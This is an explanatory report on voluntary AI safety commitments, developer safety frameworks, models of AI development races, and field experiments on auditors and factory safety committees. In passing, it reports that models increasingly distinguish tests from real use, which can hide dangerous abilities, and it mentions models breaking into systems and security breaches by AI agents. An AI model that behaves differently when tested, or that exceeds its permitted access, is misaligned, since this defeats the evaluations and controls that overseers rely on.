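# Voluntary safety commitments by AI developers: whether they change behaviour, and what outside monitors and employees add

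## What AI companies have promised and what it means for a promise to work

A voluntary safety commitment is a public promise that a company makes about its own conduct when no law obliges it to. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, have promised to look for dangerous abilities in a model before releasing it, guard it against theft, publish what they find, and in extreme cases hold the model back. Governments brokered several of these promises. Clothing brands and chemical manufacturers adopted codes of conduct decades earlier. These are written standards that a company or industry sets for itself or its suppliers. Most of the measured evidence on whether such promises work comes from industries like these.

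### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to eight commitments. According to the full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, which means having people attack a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do, with outsiders as well as staff taking part;
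2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a model, against thieves and disloyal insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and proper uses of each significant new model;
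7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these promises are much more definite than others. An outsider can easily find out whether a company pays bounties for reported flaws, but nobody could say when a company has failed to give research "priority". The commitments that mention particular models cover only generative models more powerful overall than any on the market in mid-2023, which excludes GPT-4 and Claude 2, the leading systems that summer. The companies said they intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text does not assign anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for a breach.

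Eight more companies signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as a bridge to government action. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

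### The Seoul commitments and the companies' own safety frameworks

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that others had joined by February 2025.

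The signatories repeated most of the 2023 promises and added a stricter one. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, sets out the procedure. A company assesses a model's risks throughout its life. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explains how its safeguards will keep the risk below them. If no safeguard can do that, the company will not develop or deploy the model. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework describing this process before the next summit, in France.

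The companies kept a lot of discretion, though. They choose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They may withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess whether they keep their commitments, so a company could comply by saying that no outsider does. The agreement sets out no consequences for a breach. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the agreement at the time but said regulation would have to accompany it.

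A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which model capabilities it considers dangerous and which safeguards they require. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. The developer describes a route to catastrophe, such as a novice building a biological weapon with a model's help, and defines the level of ability at which a model would open that route. It then tests for that ability at set times and ties each level to safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's version 2.2, for example, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's framework has a "High" level, at which the company must sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying a model, and a "Critical" level, at which safeguards must be in place even during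 development.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). All twelve covered safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the document. Nine stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development. The other four, Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, stated no conditions for halting development, although the promise they had signed at Seoul covered development as well as deployment. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes six Seoul signatories that had published no framework, among them Mistral and Zhipu. According to the list, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

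In most cases the developer decides whether its model has crossed a threshold, and it can also rewrite the thresholds. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, up to version 3.4. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, though they still draft much of its content themselves. California is one of a few exceptions, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second International AI Safety Report, found that most initiatives for managing AI risk remained voluntary.

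### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary in a weaker sense. Companies do not have to sign it, but the AI Act of 2024 binds them whether or not they do. The Act places duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and heavier ones on those whose models pose "systemic risk" (the Act's term). Signatories can use the code to show that they meet these duties, while other companies have to show it some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

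That chapter resembles a safety framework but leaves signatories less discretion. Under Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, they must define measurable tiers, based on model capabilities, for each systemic risk they identify. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached.

The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance. From August 2026, the Act as adopted allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The fine is for breaking the Act, so a company that broke the code but met its legal duties by other means would owe nothing, while a company that had never signed could still be liable. If signatories behave well in Europe, it will therefore be hard to separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the law.

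### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the Accord, the companies and auditors they bring in are responsible for scrutinising models. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), contrasts this with a presidential order of the previous June, which had called for a voluntary scheme for the government to review models before their public release.

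The signatories agreed to four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and deployment for hazards including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models breaking into systems they should not enter. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it reveals. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board receives the internal and external reports and makes sure management acts on them.

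The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force. As the National Law Review points out, it neither assigns a federal agency to supervise compliance nor provides for penalties. The Accord also does not specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, or whether anyone outside the company will read the results. After administration officials met the companies on 3 December 2026, the White House said the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

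Existing law offers one possible sanction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, and a company that announces a safeguard and does not maintain it may have done so. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites this argument in the Accord's favour but adds that nobody has settled who decides whether controls are "robust", or whether a clean audit would protect a company from legal action. The argument should in principle apply to the 2023 and Seoul promises too, since companies also made those in public. However, a company can avoid this legal risk by making no promises. By late October 2026 the FTC had opened an investigation into several AI companies over possibly unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026),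 places the investigation in the context of a wave of security breaches by AI agents and does not link it to any broken commitment.

### Four senses of "effective"

People who disagree about whether such promises work are often measuring different things. For example, they can measure the promise of outside red-teaming before release in very different ways.

*Adoption* is the easiest to establish, because a company has adopted the rule if it has signed the promise or written it into its own policy. By that measure, at least 23 organisations had adopted outside red-teaming by July 2024. Sixteen had signed the White House commitments, and seven more had signed only the Seoul text, which also includes external red-teaming. The commitments are not equally explicit about when testing happens. In the numbered text of July 2023, the companies committed to a testing regime that draws on independent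 experts "for all major public releases", while the announcement of September 2023 states outright that the testing comes before release.

*Implementation* means that outsiders get to test the model, with enough access, time and freedom to find something. Signing a commitment does not guarantee this, as a related promise shows. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before deployment. According to Computer Weekly, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet provided that access. This is a single press report from less than six months after the promise, and it does not establish whether the companies refused or were slow.

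The public presumably cares about *harm reduction*, but faithful testing does not guarantee it. The testers also have to find the danger, and the company has to respond. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In those cases the process worked as intended, at least up to the point of adding safeguards. They also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a company could test in good faith and still miss a dangerous ability.

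Researchers use the word *decoupling* for two gaps. The first is between the policies an organisation has formally adopted and what it does, and the second is between what it does and the result it is meant to produce. Inspection can narrow the first gap, while the second calls for a better test or a better rule.

*Additionality* is the part of a company's conduct that would not have happened without the commitment. OpenAI had already brought in outside experts to probe GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, four months before the White House announcement. The signatories also acknowledged in the White House text that robust red-teaming is "essential for building successful products", which is a reason to do it with or without a promise. A company could therefore have a perfect record of outside testing even if the commitment changed nothing. Comparing signatories with other companies raises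 the same doubt, because careful companies may be more willing to sign. A difference that existed before anyone signed is a *selection effect*. The promise to withhold a model is a better test of additionality, since keeping that promise means giving up revenue.

Additionality also depends on what the promise is compared with. A weak promise may be a small gain over no promise, but it could be a loss if it took the place of a law that would otherwise have passed.

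### Who checks, and what employees can do

A company can check itself, as the Accord's internal team is supposed to do. Internal checkers know the systems well, but they answer to managers who want to release the product. A customer can also check a company, as when a clothing brand inspects the factory that sews its shirts or a bank tests a model before building a service on it. Customers have leverage because they can take their business elsewhere, but they also want low prices and prompt delivery, and they have little reason to look for harms to strangers.

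*Third-party monitoring* is checking by a body that is neither the company nor its customer, whoever pays for it. The term therefore covers both a government institute and an auditor paid by the company, though their incentives are very different. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to some of its internal systems and staff. This evaluator may see things that a tester with access only to the finished model would miss.

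Employees see more of what a company does than any visitor. *Worker voice* means any channel through which they can raise problems and influence the response. A union can bargain over the response, and a joint committee can discuss it with management. A hotline carries individual complaints but may give employees no influence over what happens next. Open letters and whistleblowing take the matter outside the company, usually at some risk to the people who speak. The 2023 and Seoul texts provide no channel for employees to report a broken commitment, and they mention employees largely as potential insider threats.

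Codes of conduct for factories add a distinction between outcome standards and process rights. *Outcome standards* are rules about measurable working conditions, such as fire exits, hours and pay. *Process rights* are workers' rights to organise, bargain and be free from discrimination. An inspector can count fire exits in a single visit but may miss threats against union members, because managers can make them after the inspector leaves.

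### Kinds of evidence

Theory can show under what conditions a company gains by keeping a promise that nobody can enforce, for instance when customers or investors would punish a breach. It cannot show how often those conditions hold.

Field experiments come closest to measuring additionality. If researchers randomly choose which factories get a new kind of auditor or a workers' committee, the two groups should differ only by chance at the start, so the change probably caused any later difference. The result applies to those factories in that country, and applying it to a software company requires further argument. No one has randomly assigned AI companies to sign or not sign commitments, and with about twenty signatories at Seoul, the sample would be small anyway.

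Statistical studies of existing programmes cover many more firms, sometimes thousands over many years. Their weakness is the selection effect, which researchers try to remove by comparing similar firms or by following the same firm before and after it joins. Case histories can show how a code failed, who knew and what they did about it. But people tend to write them about disasters and celebrated successes, so they are a poor guide to how often either happens.

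The evidence on AI companies is newer and thinner. Scorecards compare published documents with published promises, so they measure adoption and disclosure fairly well but conduct inside the company much less well. Decisions such as delaying a release or rewriting a threshold show what a company did when a promise was hard to keep, though outsiders often have only the company's account of why. Reports from outside evaluators and employees can test that account, but so far they come from only a handful of companies, and those that give evaluators access may be the ones that already had the least to hide.

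## Theory: when a company has reason to keep an unenforced promise

Managers who care only about their company's interests may still keep a promise that no court would enforce. They have reason to do so when

c ≤ p × q × L + r

Here c is the cost of keeping the promise, including any ground lost to rivals. On the other side, p is the chance that someone finds a breach, q is the chance that a discovered breach has consequences, and L is what the company then loses. r is what the company gains from compliance whether or not anyone checks, such as a product that fails less often.

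Suppose an AI company has promised to let outsiders test a model before release. With figures invented for illustration, keeping the promise costs the company $50 million, mostly through delay. A breach that has consequences costs it $400 million, and r is zero.

| Situation | p | q | Expected loss from a breach | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.2 | 0.25 | $20m | Breaks the promise |
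| Monitor | 0.8 | 0.25 | $80m | Keeps the promise |
| Monitor, but consequences are rarer | 0.8 | 0.1 | $32m | Breaks the promise |

In the last row, the monitor would catch four in five breaches, but the company still does better by breaking its promise. Even a perfect monitor would raise the expected loss to only $40 million, so detection alone is not enough to make the company keep its promise.

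L covers only what the company itself loses. A model that does $10 billion of damage to strangers adds nothing to L unless lawsuits, lost customers or new laws make the company bear some of the loss. If r were $60 million, the company would run the tests anyway and the promise would change nothing. To change conduct, a promise has to raise p, q or L. It can do this because journalists know what to look for, and customers who would have accepted an untested model may resent a broken pledge. Vague wording removes much of this effect because it makes a breach hard to prove. The value of c can also change, since a company may sign when compliance looks cheap and distant, then face the full cost in the week a rival launches.

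### Sharing a reputation

For many industries, part of L comes from public anger. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, lists boycotts, lawsuits, protests, trouble hiring good staff and the threat of legislation. If outsiders could tell careful companies from careless ones, they could direct this pressure at the careless ones, and each company would have its own reason to be careful. Often they cannot, so they punish the largest and most visible company, or the whole industry. After the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the shares of other chemical companies fell too.

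Every company benefits when the industry looks responsible, so each can *free-ride* on that shared reputation while others bear the expense of maintaining it. If the $400 million loss in the illustrative case fell equally on five companies, the one that broke the promise would lose only $80 million. To deter it, the chance that someone both finds the breach and acts on it would have to be 62.5 per cent, up from 12.5 per cent.

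Some groups have solved the problem of free-riding by punishing their own members. Lenox mentions New England lobstermen who cut the buoys off the traps of people who overfish, and eleventh-century Mediterranean traders who ostracised cheats. Modern companies have fewer options because they cannot destroy a rival's property, antitrust law restricts joint boycotts, and a member that dislikes its punishment can leave the programme. Even with free-riding, a few companies with a great deal to lose may keep a programme going by themselves if membership costs them less than the regulation they expect without it. That could apply to frontier AI, where a handful of large developers attract most of the attention.

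Companies with the worst records also have the strongest reason to join a weak code. Membership can reassure customers and help a company argue in court that it took proper care, and these companies benefit most from that protection if nobody screens applicants or expels offenders. Economists call this problem *adverse selection*, and Lenox and Nash compared four trade associations' programmes to study it. Companies may also take less care once membership protects them, which is *moral hazard*. Lenox sees signs of both in Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, which relied on members to monitor themselves in its first decade.

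The selection effect can therefore run in either direction. A demanding code with real penalties should attract companies that already comply, because they would have to change little, while an undemanding code should attract companies that want to deflect criticism. Anyone who compares signatories with non-signatories needs to account for the kind of code involved, or a useless code may look effective or a useful one ineffective.

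### Keeping the letter of a promise

The condition concerns whether a company keeps its promise, but keeping it may not achieve anything. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call the gap between rules and conduct *policy–practice decoupling*, and the gap between conduct and its intended result *means–ends decoupling*. They argue that researchers have focused on the first and neglected the second, even as outside pressure pushes organisations to follow their own policies.

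An AI company might promise to publish a safety report with each major model. If it skips the reports, that is policy–practice decoupling, and anyone can detect it by looking online. If it publishes 200 careful pages on risks that hardly matter and spends no extra effort on the ones that do, it has kept its promise but the public is no safer. A monitor working from a checklist raises the chance of detection, p, only for the skipped report. It could make the second problem worse if staff move from hard questions that aren't on the checklist to easy ones that are.

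### Auditors who need the client

The value of p depends on both the monitor's skill and its willingness to report what it finds. In many industries the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who reports a serious breach may lose next year's contract, and other clients may hear that it is strict. A lenient auditor usually faces no penalty unless someone checks its work.

The auditor therefore faces a version of the same condition. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an honest report would cost an auditor $10 million in future fees, while a false one would carry a 5 per cent chance of exposure and a resulting loss of $20 million. The expected cost of lying is $1 million, so an auditor who thinks only of money will lie. A company that expects this can treat p as close to zero, however competent the auditor is.

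The obvious remedies are to have someone other than the company choose and pay the auditor, and to recheck a sample of the audits. Researchers tried this combination on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. But even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission to come back, and may soften a report to get it.

### Employees: exit and voice

Employees often know about a breach before any auditor arrives. Hirschman (1970), in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation goes wrong. They can leave without trying to fix the problem (*exit*), or stay and press for change (*voice*). He argued that loyalty inclines people to stay and speak.

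Exit hurts a company when skilled staff are scarce, so it can raise L. But managers learn little from a resignation alone about what went wrong, and the company loses someone who might have noticed the next breach. Employees who use voice can explain the problem, and managers tend to take them more seriously when they could plausibly leave. This gives a sought-after researcher an advantage over a factory worker with few other job options.

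Fear of retaliation can keep nearly every employee from reporting a breach. The one who reports it may lose a job, unvested shares and a reputation in a small industry, while the benefit goes mostly to other people. Each employee would therefore prefer that a colleague report it, which is free-riding again, this time inside the company. Even when a hundred people know that a company has skipped a test, the chance that any outsider learns of it can remain low.

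Legal protection and confidential channels make it less risky for employees to speak up, and a union or an open letter spreads the risk over many people. These measures help less if reports don't lead to action, since employees then have little reason to take any risk. Counts of complaints are therefore hard to interpret. A company with no complaints may be well run, or its employees may be afraid to complain, and a rise in complaints after a hotline opens may mean only that speaking up has become safer.

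### Voluntary rules in the shadow of law

The fragility of these promises may be a reason to legislate at once, but defenders of self-regulation reply that companies can write and revise rules faster than legislatures can. Ferrell and Ferrell, writing for a foundation linked to the direct-selling industry, argue that self-regulation is flexible, responds quickly to new technology, and lets governments concentrate their limited resources. An FTC official made a similar point about resources in a speech on self-regulation, recalling that antitrust enforcers came to accept that they had neither the staff nor the knowledge to fine-tune every market.

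The argument from learning is stronger for AI than the argument from cost. Lawmakers often cannot tell what a technology will do until people use it widely, and by then it is hard to change. Voluntary rules let companies try procedures that a law can later copy. California did something like this with safety frameworks that companies had devised themselves. Letting incumbents write the rules is also risky. In *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, a speech he gave as FTC chairman, Pitofsky warned that companies can use self-regulation to damage rivals they fear they cannot beat in the market.

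The best-known attempt to combine the two approaches is *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1995), which proposes that a regulator begin with advice and persuasion, move to warnings and penalties if a company does not cooperate, and return to persuasion when it does. These responses form a pyramid, with most cases settled at the base and the harshest sanctions, such as withdrawing a licence, at the tip. Companies that want to comply mainly need advice, while those that calculate whether to comply need to believe that the regulator will escalate. In terms of the condition, a credible threat raises q and L even if the regulator seldom carries it out. Ayres and Braithwaite also want public-interest groups to take part in regulation, so that the company and the regulator do not settle everything between themselves.

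Braithwaite's earlier proposal in *Enforced Self-Regulation* goes further by having companies write their own detailed rules and the state punish them for violations. California's law is a partial example.

Companies may sign voluntary commitments because they fear legislation. If signing persuades politicians that legislation is unnecessary, the threat fades, and companies lose much of their reason to comply.

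### Models of competition between AI developers

For an AI developer, the largest part of c may be the ground it loses to rivals. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an idealised race in which two companies choose, round by round, whether to develop safely or unsafely. A company that works safely earns 1.0 points if its rival also works safely and 0.6 if its rival does not. A company that works unsafely earns 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one. Unsafe work therefore earns 1.4 points more whatever the rival does, and it moves the company forward one and a half times as fast. Its only drawback is the risk that builds up over the race. The designers chose these numbers, so the game illustrates the temptation to work unsafely but does not measure how strong it is in real companies.

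Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how far such a temptation might go. Each team in their model has some level of ability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's chance of causing a disaster is one minus its safety level. When no team knows anyone's ability, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ / (e × n)

and zero once μ reaches e × n. Here n is the number of teams, μ is the importance of ability relative to risk-taking, and e is "enmity", which runs from 0, when a team does not mind a rival winning, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With μ and e both at 1, the formula gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity between two teams brings it to zero.

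Surprisingly, the risk in the model rises from 50 to about 67 per cent if the two teams at full enmity learn each other's abilities. This is because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises to that model. Two developers may agree beforehand to work safely, and the agreement holds only if both accept. If one accepts and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that declines can take risks without punishment. The researchers then simulated a population in which developers copy whichever strategies do well.

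When unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work and the probability of disaster is between a third and about 78 per cent, developers would be better off collectively if they worked safely, but they drift towards unsafe work. Commitments with sanctions reduced unsafe work across much of this range. At the lower end of the range, the most successful developers offered to commit, worked safely with partners who accepted and unsafely with those who refused, and punished those who broke the commitment. When punishing harmed the punisher a lot relative to its effect, some developers made the commitment and then broke it.

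The title's claim about over-regulation depends on a model in which a disaster wipes out the gains of the developer that took the risk and hurts nobody outside the race. When Han and colleagues find risk-taking "collectively preferred" at low probabilities of disaster, they mean that it is better for developers as a group. Unlike the Seoul commitments, those in the model penalise cheating and lapse when a rival refuses to sign.

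In two papers, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study when fear of a shared disaster could make penalties unnecessary. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies in this position. Each can stop development for good, and a disaster would end both companies' profits. When the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if the other does. If each sees the other's decision immediately, neither develops past a certain point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will follow. If the news travels slowly enough, both may race until disaster comes. But when the companies trust each other only moderately, faster news can make the outcome worse, because each may wait to see the other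 stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model companies that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the danger is low relative to the profit from getting ahead, no agreement to keep pace with safety research can hold. When the danger is in a middle range relative to that profit, either restraint or racing can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

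Secrecy matters most in that middle range. Suppose safety research moves at half the companies' top speed and new models stay hidden for a year. A company that secretly abandons restraint then gains the equivalent of half a year of full-speed development before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator who reports on internal progress could shorten that delay and make cheating less attractive. The evaluator makes restraint feasible but doesn't guarantee it, because the companies could still race however short the delay.

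This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety only once, so knowing that a rival is close just increases the temptation to choose a lower one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other over time, and a company that expects a response has a reason to hold back. In principle, an evaluator could confirm that a company has kept to an agreed limit while revealing little about how close the race is.

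### Predictions that evidence can test

Companies will probably keep promises that cost them little money, such as publishing a document, more often than promises that cost them a lot, such as delaying a profitable model. They will probably break the costly ones most often when a rival is close to a release.

If the theory is right, auditors will report more breaches when the company they audit neither chooses nor pays them, but companies will behave better only if somebody acts on the reports. If conduct improves without any prospect of consequences, the theory is incomplete. Managers may, for example, have been unaware of a problem and glad to fix it once they learned of it.

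Codes that never expel members should attract worse performers than codes that do. Inspections should improve compliance with outcome standards more than with process rights, which managers can violate without an inspector seeing. Giving employees safer ways to report problems should increase the number of reports at first. Any fall in harm should come later, and only where managers have to respond. Compliance should also weaken when legislation becomes less likely, even if the wording of the promise stays the same.

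All these tests fail if r is inferred from the behaviour it is meant to explain. When a company keeps a burdensome promise with nobody watching, an observer can always say that r must have been large, and then no behaviour could count against the theory. A fair test has to estimate the benefits of compliance separately, for instance from what the company did before it promised anything.

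## Field experiments on auditors and workers' committees

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how much auditors' financial dependence on their clients matters, and whether ending it makes the audited companies behave better. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system for choosing and paying auditors, while 240 kept the old one.

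### The ordinary system in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired a private audit firm and paid it directly. The auditors had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and send their results to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

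The written rules were strict. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the sample. At that price, auditors were probably skipping some measurements. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the board gave the reports little more than a formal review.

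### Changing the auditors' incentives

The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and at the same place in the plant. Auditors knew the odds of a check but not when one would happen.
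4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000, and the quarter in between 40,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges made the same unannounced checks at some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with a second measurement under both systems. About six months after the last audits, they surveyed pollution in both groups of plants.

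### False reports just under the limit

The legal limit for suspended particulates, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit, and that 73 per cent of plants were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. When the engineering colleges measured the same pollutant, they found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent over the limit.

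The colleges' readings did not cluster just below the limit, unlike the auditors'. They would have if plants were really polluting at that level, either because cleaning up costs money and plants did only enough to comply, or because the regulator had set a limit that most plants could just meet. Some of the colleges' readings were far below the limit, which suggests that auditors invented passing figures for clean plants too, because inventing a reading was cheaper than taking one.

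The reform removed most of the false reporting. The table gives approximate results for all air and water pollutants combined, calculated from the paper's regression estimates. "Just under" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

| | Within the limit, according to the auditor | Within the limit, on repeat reading | Just under the limit, according to the auditor | Just under the limit, on repeat reading |
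|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 85% | 56% | 37% | 10% |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 18% | 9% |

False reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 16 to 31, calculated from the standard error), from about 29 per cent of readings to about 5. Auditors under the reformed system still reported about twice as many readings just under the limit as the colleges did.

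The reform changed how individual audit firms reported, rather than only bringing in more honest people. Nine firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, and those that did file may have been unusual, which could weaken the result. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the audits to resemble the full set of plants, false compliance still fell by 19 percentage points.

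### What happened to the pollution

Pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at the others, with a 95 per cent range of 0.02 to 0.41. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, the standard deviation (how much readings vary) was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment elsewhere. The legal limit for a reading was 30 milligrams per litre. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the estimated change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

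A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers argue against capping because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, with a standard error just as large. Plants that had been slightly over the limit seem to have stayed there while the worst polluters cleaned up, although the estimates for each level of pollution are too imprecise to be sure. This is probably because the reform made detection more likely at every plant, but only flagrant polluters faced much risk of a severe penalty. When the board's own inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure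 or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent.

Each plant got the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some parts would have worked alone. An auditor whose work wasn't checked could keep the higher pay or return part of it to the plant. If auditors weren't randomly assigned, those who wanted repeat business would still gain from a reputation for leniency. The accuracy bonus began a year after the other reforms, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the reformed plants declined through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But the bonus started everywhere at once, so something else could have caused the jump.

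The auditors also reported to a regulator that could punish plants. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants that later submitted audits. If the auditors had reported to a body without such powers, they might have become just as honest without any plant becoming cleaner. The experiment lasted only two years, which may be too short for auditors to start colluding with the people who check them.

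### Safety committees in Bangladeshi garment factories

After the Rana Plaza building collapsed in 2013 and killed 1,134 people, Bangladesh required factories with 50 or more workers to set up safety committees with equal numbers of workers and managers. The committees must meet at least quarterly, assess risks, recommend improvements and investigate accidents. Factory owners resisted the law because they saw it as a step towards collective bargaining, and the government did little to enforce it.

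Foreign customers enforced the labour law instead. Boudreau (2024), in *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, worked with the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of 29 mostly North American clothing buyers that included Walmart, Gap and Target. (European buyers had signed a separate agreement with unions, the Bangladesh Accord.) The Alliance's members had made a five-year commitment to improve safety at their suppliers. A factory that refused to take part in the group's programmes could lose all 29 customers, and the Alliance suspended 179 factories in this way.

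The Alliance introduced its committee programme in stages, so Boudreau could randomly choose 41 of 84 factories to go first. In each of those factories, four committee members received two days of training. The committee then wrote an action plan, and the Alliance monitored its progress intensively for six months through reports, calls and visits. The other 43 factories had to join after the study. All but one of the factories already had a committee formally, but only 15 per cent of the committees had ever assessed their factory's risks. The experiment therefore measured the effect of making an existing committee more active, and provides little evidence about the effect of creating a new one.

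Four factories dropped out, leaving 80. About five months after the first visits, the factories in the programme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on an index of compliance with the committee law, with a 95 per cent range of 0.10 to 0.33. By then 56 per cent of their committees had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15 per cent in the other factories.

Safety improved less, by 0.16 standard deviations (with a range of 0.03 to 0.28) on an index that combined physical conditions with awareness of safety. Much of the gain was in items on a checklist that a trained assessor completed on the factory floor. For example, workers in the programme more often used machines with proper guards and wore the right protective equipment. The committees did not speed up building repairs, many of which required large investments.

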